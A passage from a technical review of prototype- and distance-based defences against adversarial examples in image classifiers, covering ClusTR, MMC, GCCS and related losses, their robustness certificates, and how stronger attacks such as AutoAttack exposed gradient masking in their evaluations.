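where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. It is zero when the features sit exactly on the centroid, which is where the training tries to put them. An attack that takes its only step from the clean image, and follows this distance, starts from an almost flat place. Iterative attacks with a random start get away from it. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues that accuracy should not drop much when a tester replaces a weak attack with a stronger one, if the model is truly robust, and it found very large differences between FGSM and AutoAttack accuracy for two published defences that showed other signs of masking. Hess and colleagues ran no PGD, C&W or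 other strong iterative attack on either dataset, so their results cannot rule out masking.

The Gaussian score was more convincing as a measure of how typical an image is. On MNIST, the highest-scoring digits were clearly written and the lowest-scoring ones were hard for people to read. Images of pure noise scored near zero, whereas ordinary networks generally assigned them to a digit with more than 90% confidence.

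### ClusTR: clusters within each class

ClusTR (Clustering Training for Robustness) is another method from 2020 that takes its centres from the data. It gives each class several centres and uses k-means to assign each image to a cluster within its class, since the labels identify only the class. Training has two stages. On CIFAR-10, the network trains for 90 epochs on cross-entropy, then for 30 more on a clustering loss at a much lower learning rate. After each epoch of the second stage, k-means runs again on the current features to update the clusters. The published experiments use two clusters per class.

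ClusTR justifies its second stage with an experiment on an ordinary ResNet18 with 95.0% clean accuracy. Running k-means on the network's features and classifying images by distance to the resulting centres gave only 21.6%. The prototypes in the first theorem of Hess and colleagues would have reproduced the original 95.0% exactly, since they only rewrite the last layer. The drop is larger than one might expect from features that a linear layer separates so well, and may be partly due to how the clustering was set up. Still, it illustrates how far softmax prototypes can be from the centres that k-means finds.

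The second stage uses the magnet loss, a 2016 loss for learning distances between images. Let $m_i$ be the centre of the cluster that image $x_i$ belongs to, and let $\sigma^2$ be the average squared distance between the features and their own cluster centres. The loss is

$$L_{\text{mag}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[\, \alpha + \frac{\lVert \phi(x_i) - m_i \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} + \log \sum_{m} e^{-\lVert \phi(x_i) - m \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2} \Big]_+ ,$$

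where the inner sum runs over the cluster centres of all other classes and the bracket with a plus sign replaces negative values with zero. The second term pulls the features toward their own centre, and the third pushes them away from the centres of other classes, mostly the nearest one. Centres that belong to the same class do not repel each other. The margin $\alpha$ sets how much separation is enough. On CIFAR-10 it was 12.5, so an image that sits on its own centre and has only one rival centre nearby stops contributing to the loss when that rival is $5\sigma$ away.

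Dividing by $\sigma^2$ solves two problems of earlier losses. If the network multiplies all its features by a constant, $\sigma$ scales by the same factor, so shrinking or inflating feature space leaves the loss unchanged. Merging all the centres keeps the loss high, because the distances to the correct centre and to the wrong ones cancel. With two clusters for each of ten classes, every image then has a loss of $\alpha + \log 18$, or about 15.4, whereas well-separated clusters bring the loss to zero.

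Running k-means again after every epoch may contribute less than it seems to. In *Breaking the Reclustering Barrier in Centroid-based Deep Clustering*, Miklautz, Klein and colleagues (2024) found that in networks trained without labels, reclustering hardly changed the clusters once they were compact and well separated, even if they mixed several true classes. Reclustering began to help only when the researchers also blended the network's weights with 20% of freshly drawn random ones every 20 epochs. ClusTR's labels prevent clusters from mixing classes, but the division of each class into two clusters could also stop changing early.

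### A certificate for distance-based classifiers

ClusTR comes with a certificate that improves on the bound of Hess and colleagues. Suppose the features of $x$ are closer to centre $\mu_1$ than to centre $\mu_2$ of another class. For an altered image $x + \delta$, write $u = \phi(x+\delta) - \phi(x)$ for the movement of its features. Expanding the squares gives

$$\lVert \phi(x+\delta) - \mu_2 \rVert^2 - \lVert \phi(x+\delta) - \mu_1 \rVert^2 = \lVert \phi(x) - \mu_2 \rVert^2 - \lVert \phi(x) - \mu_1 \rVert^2 + 2u \cdot (\mu_1 - \mu_2).$$

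The prediction stays the same as long as the left side is positive. The last term can be no lower than $-2L \lVert \delta \rVert \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert$, so no perturbation changes the prediction if

$$\lVert \delta \rVert < \frac{\lVert \phi(x) - \mu_2 \rVert^2 - \lVert \phi(x) - \mu_1 \rVert^2}{2L\,\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert} .$$

The certificate is the distance in feature space from $\phi(x)$ to the flat boundary halfway between the two centres, divided by $L$, the most that the network can stretch a change. It is tight, meaning that no larger radius would be valid for every network with the same $L$. With more than two centres, the certificate is the smallest such value over all centres of other classes.

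Unlike Hess and colleagues' bound, this one can be computed without knowing where the altered image lands. It also accounts for direction. In the earlier example, with centres 10 apart, an original image 4 from its own centre and $L = 50$, the certified radius is 0.02 if the image lies on the side facing the other centre, 0.1 if off to the side, and 0.18 if on the far side. This radius is never smaller than the one certified by the hypothesis margin (half the difference between the image's distances to the two centres), which later work on nearest-prototype classifiers uses. Multiplying the features by ten again leaves the certified radius unchanged, since the numerator and the denominator both grow a hundredfold.

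As with the earlier arguments, the weak point is the Lipschitz constant $L$. The magnet loss is computed only on clean images, and although the network can't lower the loss by scaling its whole feature space, it can still stretch some input directions much more than others. The designers used the certificate to motivate the loss and tested the networks with PGD. At a budget of 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$, a perturbation can have an $\ell_2$ length of 1.74, so a network with an $\ell_2$ Lipschitz constant of 50 would have to keep its features 87 units from every boundary for the certificate to cover the attack.

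### ClusTR under PGD

The next table gives accuracies in percent at a budget of 8/255. PGD used a step size of 2/255 and ten random restarts, and the number after "PGD" is the number of steps. Free adversarial training saves compute by using each gradient computation for both the attack and the weight update. TRADES adds a penalty for differences between the network's predictions on clean and attacked images. QTRADES, a quick version from the ClusTR paper, replaces the several attack steps of TRADES with a single step from a random starting point.

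| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | SVHN clean | PGD-20 | PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 95.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 98.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Free adversarial training | 86.0 | 46.3 | 46.2 | 87.0 | 46.5 | 46.1 |
| Adversarial training after ImageNet pre-training | 87.3 | 57.4 | 57.2 | 85.1 | 47.2 | 46.7 |
| TRADES | 84.9 | 56.6 | 56.4 | 91.6 | 57.5 | 55.3 |
| Magnet loss from the start | 83.1 | 23.7 | 22.5 | 92.0 | 40.7 | 38.6 |
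| ClusTR | 87.3 | 49.0 | 47.8 | 94.3 | 50.8 | 50.8 |
| QTRADES | 81.1 | 44.2 | 43.4 | 86.4 | 43.1 | 42.2 |
| ClusTR with QTRADES | 91.0 | 74.4 | 74.0 | 95.1 | 84.8 | 84.8 |

The ClusTR paper reports that its method outperforms adversarially trained networks by up to 4%. That is true of free adversarial training, but TRADES did better than plain ClusTR under PGD on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training with pre-training also did better. Even so, 49% accuracy under PGD with ten restarts would be remarkable, if it held up, for a network that never trained on an attacked image. ClusTR also lost almost eight points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 compared with ordinary training.

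The short second stage accounts for much of the difference. Training with the magnet loss from the start gave 23.7% accuracy under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10. Using the same loss only to fine-tune a trained network raised that to 49.0% and improved clean accuracy by four points. The certificate doesn't explain this gain, because it holds for any network with distance-based predictions, however the network was trained. Adding QTRADES to the fine-tuning raised robust accuracy by another 25 points and clean accuracy by almost four. On CIFAR-100, where fine-tuning lasted 60 epochs, the combination reached 69.3% clean accuracy and 52.5% under PGD-20. Adversarial training with pre-training, the best competitor under attack, reached 59.2% and 34.2%.

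The figures for ClusTR combined with QTRADES are hard to believe. QTRADES alone reached 44%, which is typical for adversarial training with a single attack step. *ZeroGrad* (2021) lists four such methods with 43% to 45% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's 2018 to 2024 collection reached 75.3% under AutoAttack. In 2020, ClusTR with QTRADES reported accuracy within about a point of that under PGD, using a small ResNet18, no extra data and 30 epochs of fine-tuning. PGD is an easier test than AutoAttack, so the figures don't contradict each other, but they suggest that PGD was missing adversarial examples.

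Results at larger budgets suggest the same thing. With a budget of 0.1, more than three times the standard one, the combined method kept 35.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 71.6% on SVHN. Its designers took this as evidence that the robustness does not depend on the budget. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* treats nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5 as a sign of gradient masking, because an attacker with that budget can turn any image uniform grey. A budget of 0.1 is much smaller, so that argument does not apply directly. But accuracy on SVHN fell by only 13 points when the budget more than tripled, and a test at much larger budgets would have shown whether it ever reaches zero.

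The ClusTR paper also reports an adaptive attack, which maximised the magnet loss instead of cross-entropy. It lowered the combined method's accuracy from 74.0% to 66.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 84.8% to 78.8% on SVHN. The paper calls the drop marginal, but changing only the attack's objective exposed hundreds of test images that ordinary PGD had missed with 100 steps and ten restarts. The adaptive attack may also have been weaker than it could be, because the magnet loss and its gradient are both exactly zero for any image that is separated by more than the margin $\alpha$. If the attack used the loss unmodified, it had no gradient to follow on the best-clustered images unless the random start happened to move them out of the flat region. Removing the cut-off at zero, a one-line change, would have fixed this. The paper explicitly does not claim robustness to attacks other than PGD, and says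 that other attacks may find weaknesses in the method.

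## 2020: stronger attacks retest the early defences

By 2020 most designers of defences attacked their own work before publishing it, usually with attacks they described as adaptive. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Mądry checked how good those attacks were by building a new attack for each of thirteen defences from three leading machine learning conferences. They got past all thirteen using only well-known techniques, which the original testers had mostly used on the wrong objective or for too few steps.

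One of the thirteen was MMC, the loss that pulls features toward fixed simplex prototypes. In the same year, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models, including two trained with MMC and one with prototype conformity loss.

### The attack on MMC

Tramèr and colleagues chose MMC to represent the many defences that replace softmax cross-entropy with another training loss. They expected it to be one of the stronger candidates because it was the successor to MM-LDA. They remark that most of the theory in the MMC paper has little to do with the defence itself, and that an attacker can skip it. At test time the network only computes $\phi(x)$ and picks the nearest prototype.

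Tramèr and colleagues first looked at MMC's logits, which are negative distances to the prototypes. For a typical image, the highest logit was near 0 and all the others were near −200. These values fit squared distances, since with ten classes and a radius of 10, two prototypes have a squared distance of 222 and a plain distance of only 15. Softmax turns a gap of 200 into a probability of about $10^{-87}$, so the computed gradient of the cross-entropy vanishes, as it had with MM-LDA. Defensive distillation had produced similar logits, and dividing them by a large constant had been enough to break it. Doing the same to MMC lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 24% to 18%. Tramèr and colleagues found even this modest drop worrying, because rescaling the logits should not help an attack that already works.

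Their final attack ignores the logits. For each wrong class $j$, it changes the image by gradient descent to reduce

$$\lVert \phi(x') - \mu_j \rVert^2 ,$$

and an image counts as robust only if the attack fails for all nine wrong classes. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031, slightly under 8/255, accuracy fell below 0.5%.

This is essentially the feature attack that Sabour and colleagues described in 2016, with a prototype in place of the guide image. Prototype training makes the attack easier to set up because it provides a good target for each class.

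Pang and colleagues had also minimised the same distance in their own targeted PGD attack, which reduced their 32-layer network's accuracy to 26.6% after 50 steps at 8/255. That figure appears to reflect one target class per image. If attacks aimed at each of the nine wrong classes failed 26.6% of the time, independently of one another, fewer than one image in 100,000 would withstand all nine. The attacks are not independent, since some images are harder to attack than others, but the calculation shows how much a tester can miss by trying only one wrong class.

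### Why a training loss can mislead an attacker

The squared distance from the attacked image's features to prototype $\mu_k$ is $d_k$, and the correct class is $y$. Under the nearest-prototype rule, the attack succeeds when some wrong class $j$ has $d_j < d_y$.

For training, $d_y$ alone is a sensible loss. The prototypes are fixed and far apart, so features that lie close to their own prototype can't be close to another. But features that lie far from their own prototype need not be close to another, and an attacker who simply maximises $d_y$ may end up nowhere useful. Suppose two prototypes are 10 apart and the attacker's budget allows three possible positions for the features:

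| Position | Distance to correct prototype | Distance to wrong prototype | Resulting label | Attack that chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 6 | Correct | Minimise the distance to the wrong prototype |
| B | 9 | 8 | Wrong | Minimise the difference $d_j - d_y$ |
| C | 12 | 13 | Correct | Maximise the distance to the correct prototype |

An adversarial example exists at B, but both attacks that use a single distance miss it, even with a perfect search, because B isn't the point that optimises either distance. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss "consistent" if higher values always mean a stronger attack, and they found inconsistent losses in several of the thirteen evaluations. More steps and restarts don't help with an inconsistent loss, because they only make the attack better at finding A or C.

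Pang and colleagues' untargeted PGD maximised $d_y$, so it is the attack that chooses C. In high dimensions it has plenty of room to go wrong. For prototypes of equal length,

$$d_j - d_y = 2(\mu_y - \mu_j) \cdot \phi(x') ,$$

so only movement along the directions between prototypes can change the label. Ten simplex prototypes span nine dimensions. In a feature space with 256 dimensions, the attack could push the features any distance along the other 247 and raise $d_y$ the whole time without ever bringing a wrong label closer.

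The attack that broke MMC also used a single distance, so in principle it could stop at A. But it must succeed if it brings the features close enough to a wrong prototype. By the triangle inequality, features less than half the distance between prototypes (about 7.5 for MMC on CIFAR-10) from a wrong prototype are always closer to it than to the correct one. Maximising $d_y$ gives no such guarantee, however far the features move from the correct prototype.

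Cross-entropy has the opposite problem. For logits equal to minus the squared distances, it is

$$\mathrm{CE} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{\,d_y - d_j}\Big),$$

which depends on exactly the differences that decide the label. But when those differences are around −200, its gradient rounds to zero. The two obvious ways to attack MMC therefore both fail on a network that has no robustness at all. One has the right goal and no gradient, and the other has a gradient and the wrong goal.

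In another of the thirteen defences, published in 2019, Verma and Swami gave each class a fixed binary codeword, in effect a fixed prototype in the space of network outputs, and trained a set of networks to produce its digits. They reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. Their code squashed each output to between 0 and 1, took logarithms, applied softmax and then took logarithms again for the cross-entropy, which is numerically very unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed the squashing and the first logarithm, and attacked the gap between the correct class's score and the highest wrong score. This reduced accuracy to below 20%. They then targeted each wrong class separately, restarted each attempt from five random points, and accepted a success at any step instead of only the last, which reduced accuracy to below 5%.

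### How AutoAttack works on prototype networks

Designing an attack for one defence takes skill and time. AutoAttack instead runs the same four attacks on every model, with settings that Croce and Hein fixed in advance. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD, which take 100 steps per run and start with a step size of twice the budget. At intervals, they check whether fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or whether the highest loss found has stopped rising. If either is true, they halve the step size and continue from the best image so far.

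One version maximises the cross-entropy. The other maximises a ratio of logit differences, which for a target class $t$ is

$$-\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\big)} ,$$

where $z_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th highest logit. If the logits are minus the squared distances to the prototypes, the top of this fraction, with its minus sign, is $d_y - d_t$. It becomes positive exactly when the features are closer to the target prototype than to the correct one. The bottom cancels the scale, so a network gains nothing by enlarging its feature space. On CIFAR-10 the attack tries all nine wrong classes. So AutoAttack, which has no component written for prototypes, includes an attack on the differences between prototype distances.

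The third attack, FAB, also tries nine targets. The fourth, Square Attack, sends the network up to 5,000 altered versions of each image. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

In the main experiments, for all but one of 49 models without random components, AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy below what the designers had reported. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them.

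### The prototype models under AutoAttack

The table gives accuracies in percent on the full CIFAR-10 test set at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. Croce and Hein used networks that the designers had released, so poor retraining can't explain the results. The last row, for comparison, is a much larger network that uses Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training and no prototypes.

| Training | Network | Clean | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, ratio | FAB | Square | All four | Reported by designers |
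|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMC | ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 31.4 |
| Prototype conformity loss | ResNet-110 | 89.2 | 8.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 33.9 | 0.3 | 32.3 |
| MMC with adversarial training | ResNet-32 | 80.9 | 57.1 | 43.5 | 44.1 | 49.7 | 43.5 | 55.0 |
| Adversarial training | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |

The first row is the 110-layer MMC network without adversarial training. Pang and colleagues had reported 31.4% accuracy for it under 50-step untargeted PGD. The cross-entropy attack lowered the network's accuracy by only four points, while the gradient-free Square Attack lowered it by 58, a clear sign of gradient masking. The ratio attack then succeeded on every image the network had classified correctly.

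This row is also relevant to a disagreement about the original evaluation. Tramèr and colleagues write that the MMC paper used standard attacks on the cross-entropy and no adaptive ones, while Pang and colleagues write that they replaced the cross-entropy with distances to the prototypes. AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack leaves 89.5% accuracy, so a plain cross-entropy PGD is unlikely to have brought the same kind of network down to 31.4%. Pang and colleagues therefore probably did use the distance objective for their published figures, an attack that was adaptive but still inadequate. Their released code attacks the cross-entropy by default, which may have caused the confusion.

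Croce and Hein do not state whether the prototype conformity loss network they retested was also adversarially trained. Its clean accuracy of 89.2% and reported robust accuracy of 32.3% do not exactly match any figures in the original paper's main results. They are closest to those for the version without adversarial training, for which Mustafa and colleagues gave 90.5% clean accuracy, 32.6% under BIM and 27.2% under PGD. Their adversarially trained versions had over 91% clean accuracy and at least 42% under PGD. Croce and Hein therefore probably did not directly test the version combined with PGD adversarial training, for which Mustafa and colleagues reported 46.7%.

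The evaluation of this defence failed for a simpler reason than MMC's did. AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack cut accuracy to 8.2% while optimising the same quantity as the original PGD attack. Mustafa and colleagues had run PGD for only ten steps, each a tenth of the perturbation budget. Tramèr and colleagues criticise these settings in their discussion of a different defence, because ten such steps are unlikely to converge.

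Square Attack left MMC with 35.8% accuracy and prototype conformity loss with 33.9%, both slightly above what the designers had reported. These accuracies alone would not have exposed either defence, and a tester could easily have taken their agreement with the reported figures as confirmation. Pang and colleagues had reasoned in much this way about SPSA, another gradient-free attack, when its results approached those of their PGD.

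### What was left after the retests

MMC without adversarial training lost all its robustness in two independent tests, one using an attack designed specifically for it and the other using an automatic attack. The version of prototype conformity loss that Croce and Hein tested lost almost all its robustness. Compact, well-separated classes on clean images did not make either network robust at the standard budget.

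The adversarially trained MMC network kept 43.5% accuracy in the retest, 11.5 points below the reported 55.0%, while Mądry and colleagues' network lost 3 points. The 55.0% matches the figure Pang and colleagues published for untargeted adversarial training, so the retest probably does not cover their targeted version, which had kept a suspicious 45.1% at twice the training budget. Some gradient masking also seems to remain in the MMC network, since Square Attack did better against it than the cross-entropy attack did. On Mądry and colleagues' network, the three white-box attacks agree to within half a point and Square Attack is the weakest, as expected when gradients are informative.

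Probably very little of the 43.5% is due to MMC, although the table isn't enough to confirm this. Croce and Hein did not test the right comparison, a ResNet-32 with the same adversarial training and ordinary cross-entropy. The nearest substitute in their results is a ResNet-18 that Wong and colleagues trained with a fast form of adversarial training and no prototypes. It had 83.3% clean accuracy and 43.2% robust accuracy, so it was slightly better than the MMC network on clean images and almost equal to it under attack.

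These figures are from 2020, and adversarial training has improved a great deal since. In spring 2026, the networks ranked fourth and fifth for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust models, had about 93% clean accuracy and 71% robust accuracy. Both were trained on 50 million additional synthetic images.

Neither 2020 study tested Gauss networks or ClusTR. Results for both come from their designers' own attacks. Both methods assign an image to its nearest centre, so a tester could attack the differences in distance with almost no extra work. ClusTR has two centres per class, so the attack would compare the distance to the nearest centre of the correct class with the distance to the nearest centre of a wrong class.

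Tramèr and colleagues wrote to the designers of all thirteen defences before publication and offered them code or adversarial examples. The designers of twelve defences agreed that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not answer the first message. The paper doesn't name the thirteenth defence, so it is unclear whether Pang and colleagues were among those who agreed. The notes to Pang and colleagues' code, *Max Mahalanobis Training*, contain no reply to the attacks.

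### A minimum test for later claims

The failures of 2020 suggest three checks that any new claim of robustness from prototypes should pass at the very least.

1. Attack the differences between distances. For every wrong class $j$, run PGD to minimise $\lVert \phi(x') - \mu_j \rVert^2 - \lVert \phi(x') - \mu_y \rVert^2$, with at least 100 steps and several random starts, and count an image as robust only if every attempt fails. If the classifier can reject inputs far from all prototypes, also try minimising the distance to $\mu_j$ alone, because the altered image must then land close enough to a wrong prototype to be accepted.
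2. Run a gradient-free attack, such as Square Attack, that queries the defended network itself. It should do worse than the white-box attack. If it does better, the white-box attack is broken and its result means nothing.
3. Increase the budget until accuracy reaches zero. Accuracy above chance at a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn any image grey, shows that the attack is failing.

Pang and colleagues had used the first objective themselves, but only in their C&W attack and not in PGD or SPSA.

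The second and third checks can both miss a masked gradient. Mustafa and colleagues showed that their defence's accuracy fell to zero as the budget grew, but AutoAttack reduced it to 0.3% at the standard budget. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* gives a clearer example from outside the prototype literature. It tested Feature Scatter, a 2019 variant of adversarial training, on a sample of CIFAR-10 images. PGD left 67.5% accuracy at 8/255, and the gradient-free SPSA seemed to confirm this by leaving 67.0%. With no limit on the perturbation, PGD brought accuracy to zero, as expected. But AutoAttack reduced it to 39% at 8/255.

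Doubling the budget to 16/255 lowered accuracy under PGD by only six points, which was a warning sign. In Croce and Hein's test of Feature Scatter, the cross-entropy attack left 64.4% accuracy, Square Attack left 59.1% and the ratio attack left 37.3%. The ratio attack, which uses logit differences, again accounted for nearly all of the further drop in accuracy, which is why the first check matters most. Even that check is only a minimum, because a defence can hide its gradients somewhere other than in the last layer. The k-winners-take-all defence, another of the thirteen, hides them with an activation function that jumps abruptly when the input changes slightly. On that network, the ratio attack left 32.3% accuracy and Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, left 20.4%, so a tester who had skipped Square Attack would have overestimated the network's robustness.

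## 2020 to 2026: later methods that rely on the shape of feature space

In the 2020 retests, MMC and prototype conformity loss provided almost no robustness on their own. Researchers still tried to gain robustness by changing how classes are arranged in feature space. Some pushed the class centroids apart between rounds of training, and others represented each class with a cloud, a ball or a block of coordinates instead of a single point. None of the methods below needs adversarial examples in its basic form, and none of the evaluations includes AutoAttack. Every accuracy below comes from a method's own designers, except where they reran an older defence for comparison.

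### Adaptive-Gravity: centroids that repel each other

Mirzaeian, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive-Gravity*, start from a trained network and repeat four steps:

1. Compute the centroid $c_i$ of every class and the spread $\sigma_i$ of its features.
2. Add up the "anti-gravity" forces that the other classes exert on each centroid,
$$F_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{\sigma_i \sigma_j}{\lVert c_i - c_j \rVert^2}\,(c_i - c_j).$$
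3. Move each centroid in the direction of its force by $G \lVert F_i \rVert / \max_j \lVert F_j \rVert$.
4. Train a new copy of the network on cross-entropy plus the squared distance between the features and the moved centroids.

Classes that are close together or widely spread repel each other most. Because step 3 divides by the largest force, the centroid subject to that force always moves by the full distance $G$, no matter how far apart the classes already are. On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-110, $G$ was 300 in the penultimate layer and 200 in the output layer, where the method also moves centroids. The network's features did not fully follow the moved centroids. After the fifth round, the classes moved further apart in the output layer but closer together in the penultimate layer. The designers ran 50 rounds and kept the result of the eighth, partly because it resisted PGD best.

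That network had 93.0% clean accuracy and 86.2% under PGD at a budget of 0.02. With PGD adversarial training added, the figures were 91.3% and 90.5%. But the undefended network kept 74.4% under the same attack, whereas Mustafa and colleagues' PGD had reduced an undefended ResNet-110's accuracy to zero at 0.03. The comparison also lists Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network at 48.5%, the figure Mustafa and colleagues had published. So ordinary training appears to beat adversarial training by 26 points, probably because Mirzaeian and colleagues compared results from their own weak attack with results from stronger ones.

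Their results also show two standard signs of gradient masking. At 0.02, single-step FGSM reduced accuracy to 90.5%, while the iterative BIM reduced it only to 92.3%. At 0.01, BIM images made on a different network, VGG-19, reduced accuracy to 88.9%, while BIM with full access to the defended network reduced it only to 92.5%. A plausible cause is that moving the output layer's class centres by up to 200 per round makes the logits very large, so the gradient of the cross-entropy vanishes.

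The C&W result is better evidence of robustness, since the attack cut accuracy to 10.4% on the undefended network but only to 83.2% on the defended one. However, the tests, like those of Mustafa and colleagues, set the attack's weight on misclassification no higher than $c = 0.1$, and a larger weight would probably have lowered accuracy further.

### The Gaussian class-conditional simplex loss

MMC pulls each image's features toward a point. *Gaussian class-conditional simplex loss for accurate, adversarially robust deep classifier training* (Ali, Migliorati and colleagues, 2023) instead sets a target distribution for each class. The network has one output per class, and the loss, GCCS, trains the outputs for images of class $k$ to follow a Gaussian centred on $70e_k$ with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, where $e_k$ is the one-hot vector for the class. The centres are equally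 far apart and form a simplex that is not centred on the origin.

The loss compares this target with the mean $m_k$ and covariance matrix $S_k$ of the class's outputs in the current mini-batch. The measure of mismatch is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. For $K$ classes and a target spread of 1, it comes to

$$L_k = \lVert m_k - 70e_k \rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}(S_k) - \log |S_k| - K,$$

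up to a constant factor. The first term puts the cloud in the right place. The trace $\mathrm{tr}(S_k)$ grows as the cloud spreads and $-\log|S_k|$ grows as it shrinks, so together they are lowest at a spread of exactly 1. A class can't collapse to a point under this loss, and it can't drift outward either.

A mini-batch holds few images of each class, and the mean and covariance capture little about outliers. Ali and colleagues therefore add $\lambda(\kappa_k - 3)$ to the loss, where $\kappa_k$ is the kurtosis, a fourth-power measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. As printed, the term keeps falling when the kurtosis drops below 3, the value for a Gaussian, so it favors tails thinner than a Gaussian's. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the term raised clean accuracy from 79.3% to 83.0% at $\lambda = 0.2$.

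The CIFAR-100 experiments cannot have used the divergence formula exactly as stated. A mini-batch of 200 contains two images per class on average, and a 100-dimensional covariance matrix estimated from two images has a determinant of zero, which makes the loss infinite. They may have used a separate variance for each coordinate instead.

At test time the network picks the largest output, which is the same as picking the nearest prototype because the centres all have the same length. Two centres are 99 apart, and in ten dimensions a typical member of a Gaussian cloud with unit spread lies about 3 from its centre. By the triangle-inequality argument, an attack would have to move its features by about 46 units. This margin is very wide in feature space, but it depends on the scale of 70, which Ali and colleagues chose because it gave the best test accuracy. Nothing in the loss limits how far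 a small change in the pixels moves the outputs.

GCCS does not lower clean accuracy. The table shows clean accuracy in percent for training from scratch with each loss, and for 100 epochs of GCCS on a network already trained with cross-entropy. Shake-Shake is a larger type of residual network.

| Dataset, network | Cross-entropy | GCCS from scratch | GCCS fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 78.6 | 83.0 | 81.5 |
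| CIFAR-10, Shake-Shake-96 | 95.8 | 96.2 | 97.1 |
| CIFAR-100, Shake-Shake-112 | 76.3 | 76.5 | 77.5 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 94.1 | 94.2 | 95.6 |

GCCS's gain with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 means little because the baseline was weak; the same architecture reached about 95% in Hess and colleagues' experiments. The Shake-Shake baselines are sound, and GCCS improved on them by between 0.2 and 1.3 points. It added less than 2% to the training time on MNIST.

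### GCCS under attack

Most notably, GCCS kept about 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD at budgets of 0.04 and above, where the competing methods fell to chance accuracy. The PGD attack used five steps. Ali and colleagues do not specify which loss it maximised, and both obvious choices are poor. With a correct output of 70 and wrong outputs of 0, the cross-entropy gradient nearly vanishes, as it did for MM-LDA. The GCCS loss has a usable gradient, but it also rises in directions that leave the label unchanged, as did the distance that Pang and colleagues' untargeted PGD maximised.

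They also ran SPSA, the gradient-free attack that Pang and colleagues had used. At a budget of 0.02, it reduced accuracy to 57% with GCCS and to about 20% with cross-entropy. This looks like a warning that their PGD attack wasn't working, although Ali and colleagues take it as confirmation. PGD uses the network's gradients, so it should do at least as much damage as SPSA. The 85% under PGD exceeds the ResNet-18's clean accuracy, so it probably belongs to the Shake-Shake network, which lost about 11 points at a budget of 0.04. SPSA took at least 26 points at half that budget, whichever network they ran it on.

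The best evidence for GCCS is still its 37-point lead over cross-entropy under SPSA, but MMC had looked just as good under SPSA before Tramèr and colleagues broke it.

The benefit appears more modest under DeepFool, which steps toward the nearest decision boundary using differences between class scores, so saturated probabilities do not interfere with it. On CIFAR-10, the average perturbation DeepFool needed was 1.7 to 1.8 times as large with GCCS as with cross-entropy. MM-LDA had shown the same pattern under C&W.

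Ali and colleagues write that GCCS outperforms conventional adversarial training. Their baseline was 100 epochs of fine-tuning on single-step FGSM examples at 0.03. With cross-entropy on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, this fine-tuning lowered the DeepFool measure from 1.43 to 0.48, although adversarial training should raise it. The comparison therefore does not show whether GCCS outperforms PGD adversarial training. In separate runs, they combined GCCS with the same FGSM examples, which in many cases barely improved on GCCS alone.

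### Balls around the prototypes

Mygdalis and Pitas (2023), in *Exploiting One-Class Classification Optimization Objectives for Increasing Adversarial Robustness*, borrow from one-class classification, the task of deciding whether an input belongs to a single known class or is an outlier. Their earlier method, hyperspherical class prototypes (HCP), gives each class a learned centre $\mu_j$ and a learned radius $r_j$. It shrinks the radii and adds a penalty for every image on the wrong side of a sphere:

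$$\max\big(0,\; \lVert \phi(x) - \mu_y \rVert^2 - r_y^2\big) + \sum_{j \neq y} \max\big(0,\; r_j^2 - \lVert \phi(x) - \mu_j \rVert^2\big).$$

The first term pulls an image into its own ball, and the other terms push it out of the other balls. The penalty is zero for an image just outside a wrong ball, so it provides no safety margin.

The 2023 extension, robust one-class classification (ROCC), adds two loss terms for pairs of images from the same class, both computed on feature vectors measured from the class centre. A contrastive term makes the two vectors point the same way. An angular term penalises the square of their inner product to stop the contrastive term from driving the features apart, although the two terms, as printed, partly oppose each other.

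Mygdalis and Pitas trained a ResNet-101 for 200 epochs on cross-entropy alone and then for 400 more with each loss. They applied each loss at two depths in the network and used no adversarial examples in training. The attack columns show accuracy on PGD images that they generated using the ordinary network, with a perturbation budget of 0.1.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 attacked | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 attacked | SVHN clean | SVHN attacked |
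|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 93.4 | – | 74.0 | – | 96.2 | – |
| Center loss | 93.8 | 57.6 | 69.8 | 40.4 | 95.9 | 86.6 |
| Prototype conformity | 92.3 | 61.6 | 68.2 | 42.6 | 95.4 | 84.9 |
| HCP | 93.3 | 60.7 | 72.8 | 46.9 | 95.9 | 86.5 |
| ROCC | 94.5 | 65.1 | 73.6 | 45.0 | 96.3 | 86.9 |

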